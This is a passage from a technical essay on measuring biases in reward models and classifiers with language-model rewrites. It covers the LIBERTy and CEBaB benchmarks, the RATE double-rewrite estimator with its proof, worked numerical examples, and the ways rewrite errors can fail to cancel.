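The total effect of a change includes the effects of its consequences, which statisticians call mediators, while the direct effect holds them fixed. Suppose a classifier adds 0.05 to the probability of a recommendation if the applicant is a man and 0.15 if the applicant has a master's degree. For this applicant, changing the gender would also change the degree, so the total effect of gender is 0.20 and the direct effect is 0.05. A rewrite that changes only the gender gives 0.05, which is the correct direct effect, but *LIBERTy* would score it as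 an error of 0.15 because it differs from the total effect by that amount.

In the causal model behind the personal statements, gender influences an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it. A classifier that had learned this model perfectly would not use the pronouns, so gender would have a total effect but no direct effect.

Reference effects on CEBaB are meant to be direct effects, because the crowdworkers had to preserve the other three aspects. Auditors of a reward model normally want to measure a direct effect too, so they tell the rewriter to change nothing else. A rewriter could therefore do poorly on *LIBERTy* and still be suited to an audit.

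This probably doesn't explain most of the reversal. Approx and the other concept-based form of matching also aim at a direct effect, since they look for a text that has the new value of the target concept and the same values of all the others, including the target's consequences. Yet their errors are 0.45 and 0.44, compared with 0.55 for rewriting, which in these experiments was explicitly allowed to adjust the consequences.

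The results on the medical posts support the same conclusion. In their causal model, only two of the seven symptoms, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, affect another symptom (both can cause a headache). For the other five, the total and direct effects are the same. If a mismatch between total and direct effects were the main problem, rewriting should do best on this dataset, but it does worst.

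### What GPT-4o changes on its own

The structural counterfactuals also contain off-target changes. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status goes from low to medium. In the causal model, this can affect only volunteering and, through it, the applicant's quality. But GPT-4o's new statement also mentions leading teams and boosting her clients' brand visibility, neither of which appears in the original. A recruiter might well prefer the new statement because of these additions, which have nothing to do with her socioeconomic status.

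In another pair, the rewrite is meant to remove slight general weakness from a patient's symptoms. It leaves out the original post's mention of fatigue but adds that the patient finds it hard to keep up with the "youthful energy" of a niece and nephew, which sounds rather like weakness.

Setting the temperature to zero makes such changes repeatable but doesn't prevent them. Changing one word in the instructions can alter GPT-4o's first sentence, and the rest of the text depends on that sentence. *LIBERTy* treats GPT-4o as part of the causal model, so whatever it writes after an intervention is by definition a consequence of the intervention, and in this sense the reference effects are exact. *LIBERTy* still calls the counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold because the texts and the process behind them are synthetic.

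The imitation argument therefore also applies to this benchmark. Matching retrieves texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same kinds of personas and templates as the references. Gemini's rewrites combine GPT-4o's prose with Gemini's edits, and three of the classifiers had trained only on GPT-4o's prose for these tasks. Some of matching's advantage may come from this shared origin, just as some of rewriting's advantage on CEBaB may come from a shared style of editing.

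The two benchmarks also differ in their rewriters, subjects, text lengths, numbers of concepts and matching methods, not just in the source of their counterfactuals, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal. A direct test of imitation would be to have people edit the texts in *LIBERTy*, then score the same rewrites against both the human edits and the structural counterfactuals. If the rewrites matched only the human edits, even where a direct effect was not the goal, the charge of imitation would have much better support than it has now.

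### Does the wording of the instruction matter?

*LIBERTy* tried four instructions for the rewriter on the personal statements, with the three trained classifiers.

| Name of the instruction | What it tells Gemini | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Change the concept and keep everything else unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | Change the concept, given a list of all concepts | 0.54 | 0.58 |
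| Fix Confounders | Change the concept and keep its listed causes unchanged | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | Keep the listed causes unchanged and adjust the listed consequences where necessary | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The appendix calls Mediators and Confounders the best of the four, and all the other experiments use it. But in the same appendix's table, Fix All does better on both measures, and Mediators and Confounders is not the best for any of the three classifiers. The choice may have made rewriting look slightly worse than necessary. It cannot explain the reversal, because fine-tuned matching has an average error of about 0.28 for the same classifiers and texts.

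Fix All also has a misleading name, because its printed instruction says that some of the listed concepts have causal links to the target and "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency". The appendix describes it as holding all the other concepts fixed, which would make it a request for a direct effect, but the instruction allows something closer to a total effect. Fix All's good result is therefore no argument for holding everything fixed.

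The Only Change instruction is the closest to what an auditor of a reward model would write, and it did worst. We would expect this if the benchmark scores rewrites on total effects and the instruction targets direct ones. But allowing other concepts to change reduced the error by at most 0.05, so either the type of effect matters little here, or Gemini did not use that permission well.

More recent models also have trouble working out what should follow from a change. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues gave eight language models short scenarios and asked them to rewrite each one with one event changed. The three most advanced models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, produced a valid edit only 54% of the time on average. In one scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives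 in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Gemini was asked to rewrite the evening as if he had played the music, and it made the sky clear, even though music doesn't affect the weather.

The models' most common mistake was altering things that the change could not have caused. They generally failed less often to alter its real consequences. These results are limited because the scenarios average only 38 words and the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the models tested, although Raghavan and colleagues report that it had high agreement with human raters. The models were also asked what would have happened, which invites more changes than an auditor's instruction to alter one attribute.

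Still, the mistake over the comet would be serious in an audit. A rewriter that has often seen flattery alongside poor advice might improve the advice when told to remove the flattery. The audit would then attribute the effect of the better advice to the missing flattery. A rewriter that edits too little at least avoids this error. For an audit of direct effects, the restraint that *LIBERTy* criticises is partly an advantage, and human edits made under the same restraint remain useful as a calibration sample.

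All of this evidence comes from classifiers. The models in *LIBERTy* predict one of three classes, and its concepts are mostly facts about a person, such as a degree or a fever, that an annotator can easily check. Its causal models have no variables for length, tone or hedging. These vary with the persona, the template and how GPT-4o tends to write, so the benchmark has no reference effect for them.

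## How does rewriting twice correct for imperfect rewrites, and when does it fail?

Gat and colleagues could rely on single rewrites only if the rewriter's errors averaged out to zero, and the results on *LIBERTy*'s medical posts suggest that they often don't. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), needs only the weaker condition that the errors, however large, are equal on average on both sides of the comparison. To achieve this, it compares rewritten texts only with other rewritten texts.

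### The procedure

1. Label each response y as having the attribute (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0), with a classifier if there are no labels already.
2. Have the rewriter switch the attribute to its other value. Call the result y′.
3. Give y′ to the rewriter and have it switch the attribute back. Call the result y″.
4. Score y′ and y″ with the reward model, using the original prompt.
5. Take the score of the version with the attribute and subtract the score of the version without it.
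6. Average these differences over the originals with W = 1 to estimate the ATT, and over those with W = 0 to estimate the ATU. The estimate of the ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the number of originals in each group.

A single-rewrite audit stops after y′ and compares it with y. The formulas, leaving out the prompt, are as follows.

| Original | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
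|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute (W = 1) | R(y) − R(y′) | R(y″) − R(y′) |
| Lacks it (W = 0) | R(y′) − R(y) | R(y′) − R(y″) |

In the last column, the original contributes only its label and the text that the rewriter starts from, not its score.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a response that contains typos. The reward model scores the original −7.6. The rewriter corrects the typos while switching the attribute, and the score rises to −5.6. When the rewriter switches the attribute back, the typos do not return, and the score is again −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is +2 or −2, depending on whether the original had the attribute. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because the 2-point difference came entirely from correcting the typos.

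The method also corrects the error in the earlier invented example, where length lowers the score by 1 point. In that example, the rewriter lengthened a short answer but also added unrequested formatting, which is worth 2 points, so the score rose from 6 to 7. If the rewriter now shortens the long version and keeps the formatting, the result scores 8. The double-rewrite estimate is 7 − 8 = −1, which is the true effect of length.

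### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues describe a response with three variables in their general proof. W is the attribute, Z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic and the language, and ξ (xi) is whatever it may change by accident, such as grammar or word choice. They then make two assumptions.

One is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it, the new text has a fresh value ξ̃ drawn from the same distribution P:

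Re(Y(W, Z, ξ), w) has the same distribution as Y(w, Z, ξ̃), with ξ̃ ~ P

Here Re(…, w) is the rewrite that sets the attribute to w. P depends on the rewriter, not on the original text. Reber and colleagues describe P as a "GPT-like" distribution of wording and grammar because the rewriter in these experiments was GPT-4o.

The other assumption is that the accidental features add to the reward without interacting with the attribute or with anything else in the response:

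R(X, Y(W, Z, ξ)) = R₁(X, W, Z) + R₂(X, ξ)

The attribute's effect may still depend on whatever the rewriter preserves. In an earlier example, length lowered the score of a correct answer by 2 points and did not change the score of a wrong one. That is not a problem here, as long as a correct answer stays correct when rewritten.

The proof takes only a few lines. For a response with W = 1, let ξ′ and ξ″ be the accidental features of its two rewrites. The expected difference in reward is

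E[R(y″) − R(y′)] = R₁(x, 1, z) + E[R₂(x, ξ″)] − R₁(x, 0, z) − E[R₂(x, ξ′)]

Because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the two expectations are equal and cancel, leaving R₁(x, 1, z) − R₁(x, 0, z). This equals the true effect, because the two texts of a perfect pair share the same ξ, so its contribution cancels there too. The same argument holds for W = 0, with the signs adjusted. The estimates are therefore unbiased (right on average) and consistent (they approach the true value as the sample grows). A single-rewrite estimate for the same response would keep an extra term, R₂(x, ξ) − E[R₂(x, ξ′)], which is the reward for the original's grammar and wording minus the average reward for the rewriter's.

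Reber and colleagues call their conditions "merely sufficient", and their proof requires only that the average reward for accidental features be equal on both sides of the comparison. For example, a rewriter whose long texts vary more in tone than its short ones violates the assumption of a single distribution, but this causes no bias if the average reward for tone is the same for long and short texts.

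The notation is also valid only if each rewrite reaches the requested value of the attribute and both passes preserve Z. These conditions can fail badly. In one sample that Reber and colleagues publish, the attribute is helpfulness and the original text summarizes a conversation about treatments for anxiety. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scores it 0.164. When asked for a less helpful version, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scores 0.047. When asked to make that more helpful, GPT-4o replied as if to a customer and asked for more details about the pills, and the score fell again to 0.040.

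The double-rewrite estimate for this response is 0.040 − 0.047 = −0.007, so helpfulness appears to lower the reward slightly, whereas the single-rewrite estimate is +0.117. GPT-4o could not restore the summary because it received only the text to be rewritten, without the prompt or the original. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the prompt could be a problem for complex attributes such as helpfulness, but expect it to matter less for length or sentiment.

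### Changes that depend on the direction

Suppose that a rewriter tends to add headings and bullet points when it lengthens a text, and to remove them when it shortens one. Let b be the reward for one unit of an off-target feature, μ₁ the average amount of that feature in texts rewritten to have the attribute, and μ₀ the average amount in texts rewritten to lack it. The feature's contribution no longer cancels, and the double-rewrite estimate becomes

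true effect + b(μ₁ − μ₀)

In the invented example, if 90% of the lengthened texts are formatted but only 30% of the shortened ones are, the bias is 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.2 points. The audit's estimate is then +0.2 instead of −1. The ATT and the ATU have the same bias, so averaging them does not reduce it, and neither does a larger sample.

Rewriting twice can even be less accurate than rewriting once. Suppose none of the originals are formatted and half of them are long. The single-rewrite estimate is −1 + 2 × 0.9 = +0.8 for the short originals and −1 − 2 × 0.3 = −1.6 for the long ones. The average, −0.4, is still wrong, but it has the right sign and half the bias of the double-rewrite estimate. The single-rewrite method does better here because it compares each rewrite with an unchanged original, whereas the double-rewrite method compares texts that the rewriter has pushed in opposite directions.

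The two estimates have opposite signs for one published sample from ELI5, a collection of answers from a forum where people request simple explanations. The question is why shaking our arms and legs after stretching makes them feel better. The original answer has about 70 words and scores 0.113. GPT-4o lengthened it to nearly 120 words, which scored 0.127, and then shortened that version to just under 60, which scored 0.138. Length raises the reward by 0.013 under the single-rewrite formula but lowers it by 0.011 under the double-rewrite formula.

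The correction behind the second figure works only partly here. The original contains a clumsy phrase about how nerves resist the stretch. GPT-4o fixed it in the first rewrite, and it stayed fixed in the second, so its effect should largely cancel. But the original also contains a leftover placeholder for a web link, which GPT-4o kept when lengthening the answer and dropped when shortening it, so any penalty for the placeholder lowers the estimated effect of length. The second rewrite is also shorter than the original, so the two estimates measure different changes in length. One answer is not enough to tell whether these problems are systematic, but if they are, averaging over more answers will not remove them.

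Some evidence suggests that rewriters handle adding and removing a behaviour differently. He and colleagues report a score of 9.38 for rewrites that add a behaviour and 7.97 for those that remove one. Their paired checks, which add the behaviour to one response and remove it from another, use single rewrites but give some protection against a rewriter that polishes every text. If the behaviour has no effect, polishing raises the reward after both the addition and the removal, so the explanation fails the removal check. Polishing can also hide a small but real drop, so some true explanations fail as well. The two checks don't protect against changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If a rewriter adds formatting along with the behaviour and removes both together, a false explanation would pass both checks.

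Subtraction cannot remove this kind of error, so the remaining option is to keep it small. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) do this for a related problem, combining the scores of several language models acting as judges. They use rewrites to find which superficial features, such as verbosity or formatting, move the judges' scores together. They discard any rewrite that fails automated checks for preserved content, then compare each remaining rewrite with its original.

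Shin and Sala's correction uses products of score changes, including the square of each judge's own change, instead of a simple average. Squares are never negative, so an accidental rise in one text cannot offset an accidental fall in another. Their guarantee is therefore a limit on the error, and the correction is accurate if the flaws in the rewrites and the sampling error are small relative to the effect of the features under study. RATE's guarantee is stronger, because it can recover the exact effect on average even from rewrites with large flaws, but only if the flaws match. An auditor who cannot check whether they match may prefer a method that requires them to be small.

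### Changes that alter the effect itself

The double-rewrite method compares only texts written by the rewriter. If an accidental change in rewriting affects how the reward model responds to the attribute, the method can correctly estimate the attribute's effect on the rewrites but be wrong about its effect on the originals.

Now suppose the effect of length depends on formatting. A longer answer loses 1 point in plain text but gains half a point in formatted text, perhaps because headings make it easy to skim. None of the originals have any formatting, and the rewriter adds it to every answer, whether it is lengthening or shortening the text. The true effect for the originals is −1, but the double-rewrite estimate is +0.5 because y′ and y″ are both formatted. The estimate is wrong even though the off-target change is identical on the two sides.

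In general, if the effect of the attribute is a + cξ, where c is the strength of the interaction, the double-rewrite method estimates a + cμ, where μ is the average of ξ in rewritten text. The error is c times the difference between μ and the average of ξ in the originals. In the example, a is −1, c is 1.5, and rewriting changes formatting from 0 to 1, so the error is 1.5 points.

Something similar could happen in one of the samples that Reber and colleagues took from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations with an AI assistant. The original response asks the user to clarify what "task rabbit" means. When asked to make the sentiment positive, GPT-4o explained the service instead, and it kept the explanation when it switched the sentiment back. ArmoRM's scores for the three texts are 0.077, 0.108 and 0.094. The single-rewrite estimate of 0.031 includes any difference in reward between explaining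 the service and asking for clarification. The double-rewrite estimate of 0.014 removes that difference, but it measures the effect of a cheerful tone in an explanation, while the audit was supposed to measure it in a clarifying question. Reber and colleagues noticed that the rewriter often answered questions in this way and added instructions telling it not to.

This failure is not always a disadvantage. The originals in an audit are usually a convenience sample, and an auditor may care more about the text a language model will produce during training. If that model already writes polished, well-formatted prose, the effect in rewritten text may be closer to the one that will influence its training. But the auditor should then say that the estimate applies to polished text of this kind.

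### Changes that build up with each pass

RATE's assumptions imply that a second rewrite is no more altered than the first, because the accidental features of both come from the same distribution. This is plausible for typos, since a rewriter that has corrected them all has none left to correct. It is less plausible for gradual changes, such as when each rewrite makes the tone a little more formal or drops another detail.

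Suppose each rewrite makes the text slightly more polished, and the reward model adds 0.6 points for this each time. Length still lowers the score by 1 point, and all the answers are correct.

| Original | R(y) | R(y′) | R(y″) | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5 | 6.6 | 6.2 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Short | 6 | 5.6 | 7.2 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

When the original is long, the double-rewrite comparison uses a long text that has been rewritten twice and a short text that has been rewritten once. The extra rewrite polishes the long text, so length looks less harmful than it is, and the estimated ATT is 0.6 too high. When the original is short, the short text gets the extra polish, so length looks more harmful than it is, and the estimated ATU is 0.6 too low. If each rewrite made the text worse instead, the estimated ATT would be too low and the estimated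 ATU too high.

With equal numbers of long and short originals, the average is exactly −1, and an auditor who reports only the ATE would see nothing wrong. If 80% of the originals are long, the estimate is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × (−1.6) = −0.64. For a reward of d per pass and a share p of originals with the attribute, the bias in the ATE is d(2p − 1), which is zero only when the two groups are the same size.

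A wide gap between the estimated ATT and ATU can be a warning of drift but doesn't prove it, because the true effects can differ too. Reber and colleagues expect them to differ in general, and note that human preferences are also often asymmetric.

The single-rewrite estimates in the table are the same two numbers in the opposite order. When each pass changes the reward by the same amount, the second rewrite only reverses the sign of the bias. More generally, if the passes affect both groups alike, the size of the bias in a single-rewrite ATT or ATU equals the size of the change from the first pass, and in the double-rewrite version it equals the size of the change from the second. Rewriting twice therefore helps to the extent that the rewriter makes most of its accidental changes in the first pass. In the typo example, the first pass added 2 points to the reward and the second added none,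 which is the best case for the method.

An auditor could check for drift by rewriting twice more and comparing the second rewrite, y″, with the fourth, which has the same attribute value. If the average reward differs between the two, accidental changes are still building up.

### Comparing originals with second rewrites

Researchers can also use the second rewrite to check the rewriter. An original and its second rewrite have the same value of the attribute, so if the rewriter changed nothing else, the second rewrite would be identical to the original and get the same reward. This check may have been the original purpose of rewriting twice, since Reber and colleagues thank Nikolaos Ignatiadis for suggesting rewrites of rewrites as a way to find out whether the rewrites are perfect counterfactuals.

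Reber and colleagues made this round-trip comparison for sentiment in HH-RLHF, with ArmoRM as the reward model, and found that the originals and the second rewrites have different reward distributions. The mismatch was smaller for length in ELI5, but still large enough to make the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU differ drastically.

The two estimates differ by exactly the change in reward from the original to its second rewrite. The double-rewrite estimate minus the single-rewrite estimate is R(y″) − R(y) for an original with the attribute and R(y) − R(y″) for one without it. Comparing the estimates shows whether the choice of method matters for a given audit, but not which method is right.

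For the same reason, a mismatch is not evidence against the double-rewrite method. The method's assumptions allow for a mismatch, since the first rewrite replaces the original's grammar and wording with the rewriter's. A mismatch does show that a single rewrite is not a perfect counterfactual, or that something is wrong with the labels. For example, one HH-RLHF response calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup but is labeled as negative in sentiment. GPT-4o first rewrote the response to describe the soup as wonderful, then rewrote it again to describe the soup as disappointing, in order to restore the labeled sentiment. The reward fell from 0.100 for the original to 0.051 for the second rewrite, apparently mostly because the original was not negative.

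The comparison needs to be made separately for originals with and without the attribute. Reber and colleagues list ArmoRM's scores for eight ELI5 answers, four short and four long, with length as the attribute. The average scores are below.

| Originals | R(y) | R(y′) | R(y″) | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
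| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

Over the round trip, the short answers gained 0.025 and the long ones lost 0.009. The eight answers pooled gained only 0.008, but the single-rewrite estimate of the ATE (0.019) and the double-rewrite estimate (0.002) differ by 0.017. The pooled figure is smaller because opposite shifts partly cancel when pooled, while they add up in the difference between the estimates. If both groups had gained the same amount, the pooled comparison would have shown the whole shift and the two estimates would have agreed.

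Eight answers are far too few for a conclusion about ELI5, but uniform polishing would not produce this pattern, because it would have raised the long answers' scores too. Perhaps shortening removed details that GPT-4o could not restore. If so, the second rewrites of the long answers are not fair substitutes for the originals.

A match is reassuring about changes that persist, such as corrected typos, provided that the reward model scores them and they don't offset each other. But it provides no reassurance about changes that the rewriter undoes in the second rewrite. Suppose the invented reward model gives a short, correct answer a score of 6. The rewriter lengthens it and adds formatting, for a score of 7, then shortens it and removes the formatting, for a score of 6. The second rewrite may be identical to the original. Both methods estimate the effect of length as +1 when it is really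 −1, and their agreement would make the error more convincing. This is the extreme case of a direction-dependent change, and an audit of sycophancy might well produce it, because a rewriter could add a sentence of praise to make an answer more flattering and delete that sentence to make it less so.

A rewriter that changes nothing also produces a perfect match. In one of the helpfulness samples, an answer about Jesus meeting a woman at a well scores 0.15391 before the first rewrite, after it and after the second, presumably because GPT-4o left the text unchanged. Judged only by its scores, this answer would count as a perfect round trip and as evidence that helpfulness has no effect on the reward. Reber and colleagues warn that language models with safety training tend to avoid making a text less helpful, and they recommend reading the rewrites to check that the attribute has changed.

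## What have tests with known answers shown about double rewriting?

The double-rewrite method needs the errors in its rewrites to be equal on both sides of a comparison, and reading a few rewrites will not show whether they are. Reber and colleagues therefore tested the method on samples in which they had made the attribute correlate with another property of the text. As that correlation grows, the estimated effect should stay the same if the method is sound and change if it confuses the two properties. They ran three such tests, with GPT-4o as the rewriter.

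| Test | Texts | Scored by | Attribute | Made to correlate with | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | IMDB film reviews | FsfairX | Starts with a vowel | Typos | About zero |
| Classifier | IMDB film reviews | DistilBERT sentiment classifier | Length | Positive sentiment | About zero |
| HelpSteer | Responses to prompts, rated by people | ArmoRM | Helpfulness | Complexity | Positive, size unknown |

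### Typos in reviews that start with a vowel

The first letter of a film review should have almost no influence on its reward, so Reber and colleagues assumed that its true effect is close to zero. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel, then repeated the test with more and more typos. A reward model that penalizes typos will give these reviews lower scores even if the first letter has no effect.

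FsfairX gave the scores below to two reviews from this test. One is the misspelled review discussed earlier, which has typos in 30% of its words, and the other starts with a consonant.

| Original | R(y) | R(y′) | R(y″) | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

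From these two reviews, the naive method estimates the effect of a vowel as −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. The single-rewrite average is −1.0 and the double-rewrite average is −0.05. The full experiment gave the same pattern. As the typos became more frequent, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

This is the best evidence for the method so far. The scores came from a real reward model, and Reber and colleagues had predicted the direction of the single-rewrite estimate's error. The correction also works when the rewriter fixes only some of the typos. In one published review, GPT-4o fixed those in the opening sentence, which it had to rearrange, and left the others ("aMny ealry reviewers") in both rewrites. ArmoRM scored the original 0.052 and both rewrites 0.062. The remaining typos lower the scores of both rewrites, so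 their effect cancels when the two are compared.

But typos are an easy case. GPT-4o corrects them when rewriting in either direction, mostly on the first pass, so the test nearly guarantees that the method's assumptions hold. A rewriter that adds headings to long answers and removes them from short ones would probably pass this test, because changing the first word of a review doesn't require changing the formatting.

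Some rewrites also failed to change the first letter. In three of the ten randomly chosen samples that Reber and colleagues publish, both compared texts start with a vowel. For example, GPT-4o was supposed to make "Up until the last 20 minutes" start with a consonant but changed it to "Until the last 20 minutes". If 30% of rewrites fail this way and a vowel really adds 1 point, the average estimate would be about 0.7. When the true effect is zero, though, failed rewrites don't harm the result, so even a rewriter that never changed the first letter would do very well.

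### A sentiment classifier in place of a reward model

For the classifier test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Like a reward model, it returns a number for each text, but it should respond only to sentiment. They chose length as the attribute and measured how much making a review longer changes the classifier's estimate that the review is positive.

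They sorted the IMDB reviews into four groups and drew eleven samples from them, each with a stronger link between length and sentiment than the last. Three of the eleven are below.

| Share of positive reviews that are long | Long, positive | Short, positive | Long, negative | Short, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 |
| 75% | 3,430 | 1,143 | 1,143 | 3,430 |
| 100% | 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 |

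The paper's main text gives the sample size as 9,374, but these counts add up to about 9,148. They exclude every review whose original or rewritten version was over 512 tokens, so the test covers only fairly short texts. It also leaves out the reviews that GPT-4o lengthened the most, which had the most room for off-target additions.

In the last sample, every long review was positive and every short one was negative, so the naive method attributed the whole effect of sentiment to length. Its estimate rose steeply across the samples, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate also stayed near zero, although it became slightly more negative as length and sentiment became more correlated. An auditor using single rewrites would have reached nearly the same conclusion, so the test is much stronger evidence that rewriting beats the naive method than that two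 rewrites beat one.

The slight trend in the single-rewrite estimate must have come from an off-target change that affected positive and negative reviews differently. If the change had moved every score by the same amount, the errors would have cancelled, because the samples contain equal numbers of long and short reviews. Perhaps GPT-4o makes the sentiment of any review a little clearer. If this raises the score of a positive review by 0.02 and lowers that of a negative one by 0.02, the error in the single-rewrite estimate is −0.02 for long positive and short negative reviews, and +0.02 for the other two groups. These errors cancel when the four groups are the same size, but the last sample contains only the groups with an error of −0.02. If the second pass had made the sentiment clearer still, the double-rewrite estimate would have drifted upwards. It didn't, which suggests that GPT-4o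 made most of this change on the first pass.

Using equal numbers of positive and negative reviews can hide a worse problem, because errors in the two groups can cancel out. Suppose that GPT-4o adds praise when it lengthens a positive review and complaints when it lengthens a negative one. Length would then seem to raise the score of positive reviews by, say, 0.05 and lower that of negative reviews by 0.05. Since half the reviews in every sample are positive, the average effect would be zero at every level of correlation, and the method would pass even though its estimate was wrong for every review. Reward models don't have this symmetry. If a rewriter adds vivid detail whenever it lengthens an answer, a reward model may well score nearly all the lengthened answers higher.

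Even the zero in this test is an expectation, based on Reber and colleagues' assumption that length and sentiment were not strongly correlated in the classifier's training data. The classifier was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, so the texts in the test were also much longer than those it had learned from. The assumption is plausible, but if length did have a small effect, a method that reported it correctly would look worse than one that missed it.

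### A method that always returns zero

Both are null tests, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass them, and would do slightly better than double rewriting, which has some sampling error. A method that reported half of every true effect would also pass.

The tests still show that double rewriting removed a real confounder, because the naive estimates were badly wrong on the same samples. They do not show whether the method would detect an effect that exists. The lay summary that Reber and colleagues wrote for the ICML conference depends on its ability to do so. The summary suggests that if training fails to make a language model concise, their method can help show whether the reward model is to blame. If the method understates the effect of length, the developer will conclude that the reward model is not at fault and look elsewhere for the cause.

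### Helpfulness, where only stability can be checked

The HelpSteer test uses helpfulness, an attribute that should raise a reward model's scores. People have rated each HelpSteer response on five qualities, including helpfulness and complexity. Reber and colleagues drew samples of 5,148 responses. Helpfulness and complexity were unrelated in the first sample, but by the last, every complex response was helpful and every simple one was unhelpful.

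Nobody knows how large the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM should be. It should, however, be the same in every sample. Suppose that helpfulness adds 3 points to a complex response and 1 point to a simple one. Half the responses are complex in every sample, so the ATE is always 2. (The ATT would climb to 3 and the ATU would fall to 1, because the helpful responses are increasingly the complex ones.)

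The naive estimate grew as the correlation increased, while both rewrite-based estimates stayed nearly constant. Reber and colleagues report that double rewriting was the steadier of the two. This test is slightly stricter than the other two, because the effect is expected to be positive and a method that always returned zero would fail. But an estimate half the true size could still pass.

A stable estimate is also only partial evidence that rewriting errors cancel. Reber and colleagues suggest running tests like these to check whether they do, since an estimate with uncancelled errors should change with the correlation. That holds for errors that depend on the original text, such as corrected typos, but not for errors that depend only on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the invented rewriter described earlier, which formatted most of the texts it lengthened and few of those it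 shortened, would produce the same wrong estimate in every sample.

Drift can also go unnoticed, because its effect on the ATE cancels when half of the originals have the attribute, as in every HelpSteer and classifier sample. The effect wouldn't cancel in an audit where most responses are long or most are helpful.

The published HelpSteer samples suggest that double rewriting estimated the size of the effect poorly. When a user asked for a numbered list of hit songs from the early 2000s, the original response listed five. GPT-4o's less helpful version was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make that version more helpful, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier introduction but still listed no songs. ArmoRM scored the three responses 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the single-rewrite estimate is 0.043 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.009. Neither rewrite answers the question, so comparing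 them reveals little about the value of a helpful answer.

Reber and colleagues also publish scores for eight HelpSteer responses chosen at random, seven of which are labelled helpful. For those seven, the average reward is 0.140 for the originals, 0.103 after the first rewrite and 0.102 after the second. The single-rewrite estimate of the ATT is therefore 0.038, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero to three decimal places. It is more likely that GPT-4o could not restore what it had removed than that helpfulness has no effect on ArmoRM's reward. The same thing happened with the earlier summary of anxiety treatments, which is one of the seven. The one unhelpful response has the opposite problem. Its second rewrite is much emptier than the original, and the double-rewrite estimate (0.035) is far above the single-rewrite one (0.003). Eight responses are too few to measure the error, but they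 show how a stable estimate could be the wrong size, since GPT-4o can reduce a complex answer to one empty sentence as easily as a simple one.

### From the tests to real reward models

Reber and colleagues then audited three public reward models: FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, which the company NCSOFT built to reduce several suspected biases in FsfairX. They report effects as Cohen's d, the average difference in reward divided by the standard deviation, so that models with different scales can be compared. Across the reward models, the naive effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite effects, while the naive effects of sentiment were smaller.

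The sentiment result is evidence that double rewriting can detect an effect. If the method simply pushed every estimate towards zero, its estimate would not have been larger than the naive method's.

However, the difference between the methods does not show which is right, and confounding is not its only possible cause. The two methods may also be comparing different amounts of the attribute. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, adding 0.01 points per word. If the long responses in a dataset average 300 words and the short ones 100, the naive estimate is 2 points. If the rewriter adds or removes only 60 words, the double-rewrite estimate is 0.6 points. Both estimates are correct for the change they measure, and neither is confounded, but someone comparing them might wrongly conclude that most of the length bias was an artifact.

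This could also explain the sentiment result, because rewriters tend to exaggerate sentiment. One published film review praises the acting, complains of a "jumble of subplots" and recommends the film to people interested in India. After two rewrites, the subplots became a "rich tapestry" and the film was "highly recommended". The rewrites are further apart in sentiment than most real reviews, so we would expect a larger effect. Reporting the average word count on each side of both comparisons would show how much of the gap for length has the same cause.

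The suggestion that length bias may be mainly an artifact implies that the true effect of length is small, and small effects are the hardest to establish with imperfect rewrites. An error of 0.1 points that double rewriting fails to cancel hardly matters if the true effect is 2 points, but it can reverse the conclusion if the true effect is 0.05 points.

Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting estimates suggest that OffsetBias improved on FsfairX's length bias by less than the naive estimates imply, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity by accident. The first point makes sense if FsfairX had little length bias to remove. Comparing two reward models on the same rewrites cancels out a flaw in those rewrites only if both models respond to it equally, and OffsetBias was designed to respond differently to superficial features. If the rewriter's formatting changes with length and OffsetBias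 is less sensitive to formatting, part of the apparent difference in length bias will be a difference in formatting bias.

### Other evidence on length bias

Evidence that does not rely on rewriting twice also gives reason to doubt naive estimates. On RewardBench 2, a public set of test prompts and responses, Fein and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and reward, which is 1 if longer responses always score higher and 0 if there is no relationship. It was 0.37 for one reward model, and 0.27 and 0.30 for two others that had been trained to have no length bias. Yet several models with such training penalised length in the mathematics test described earlier, so length can have a negative effect on reward even when the two are positively correlated.

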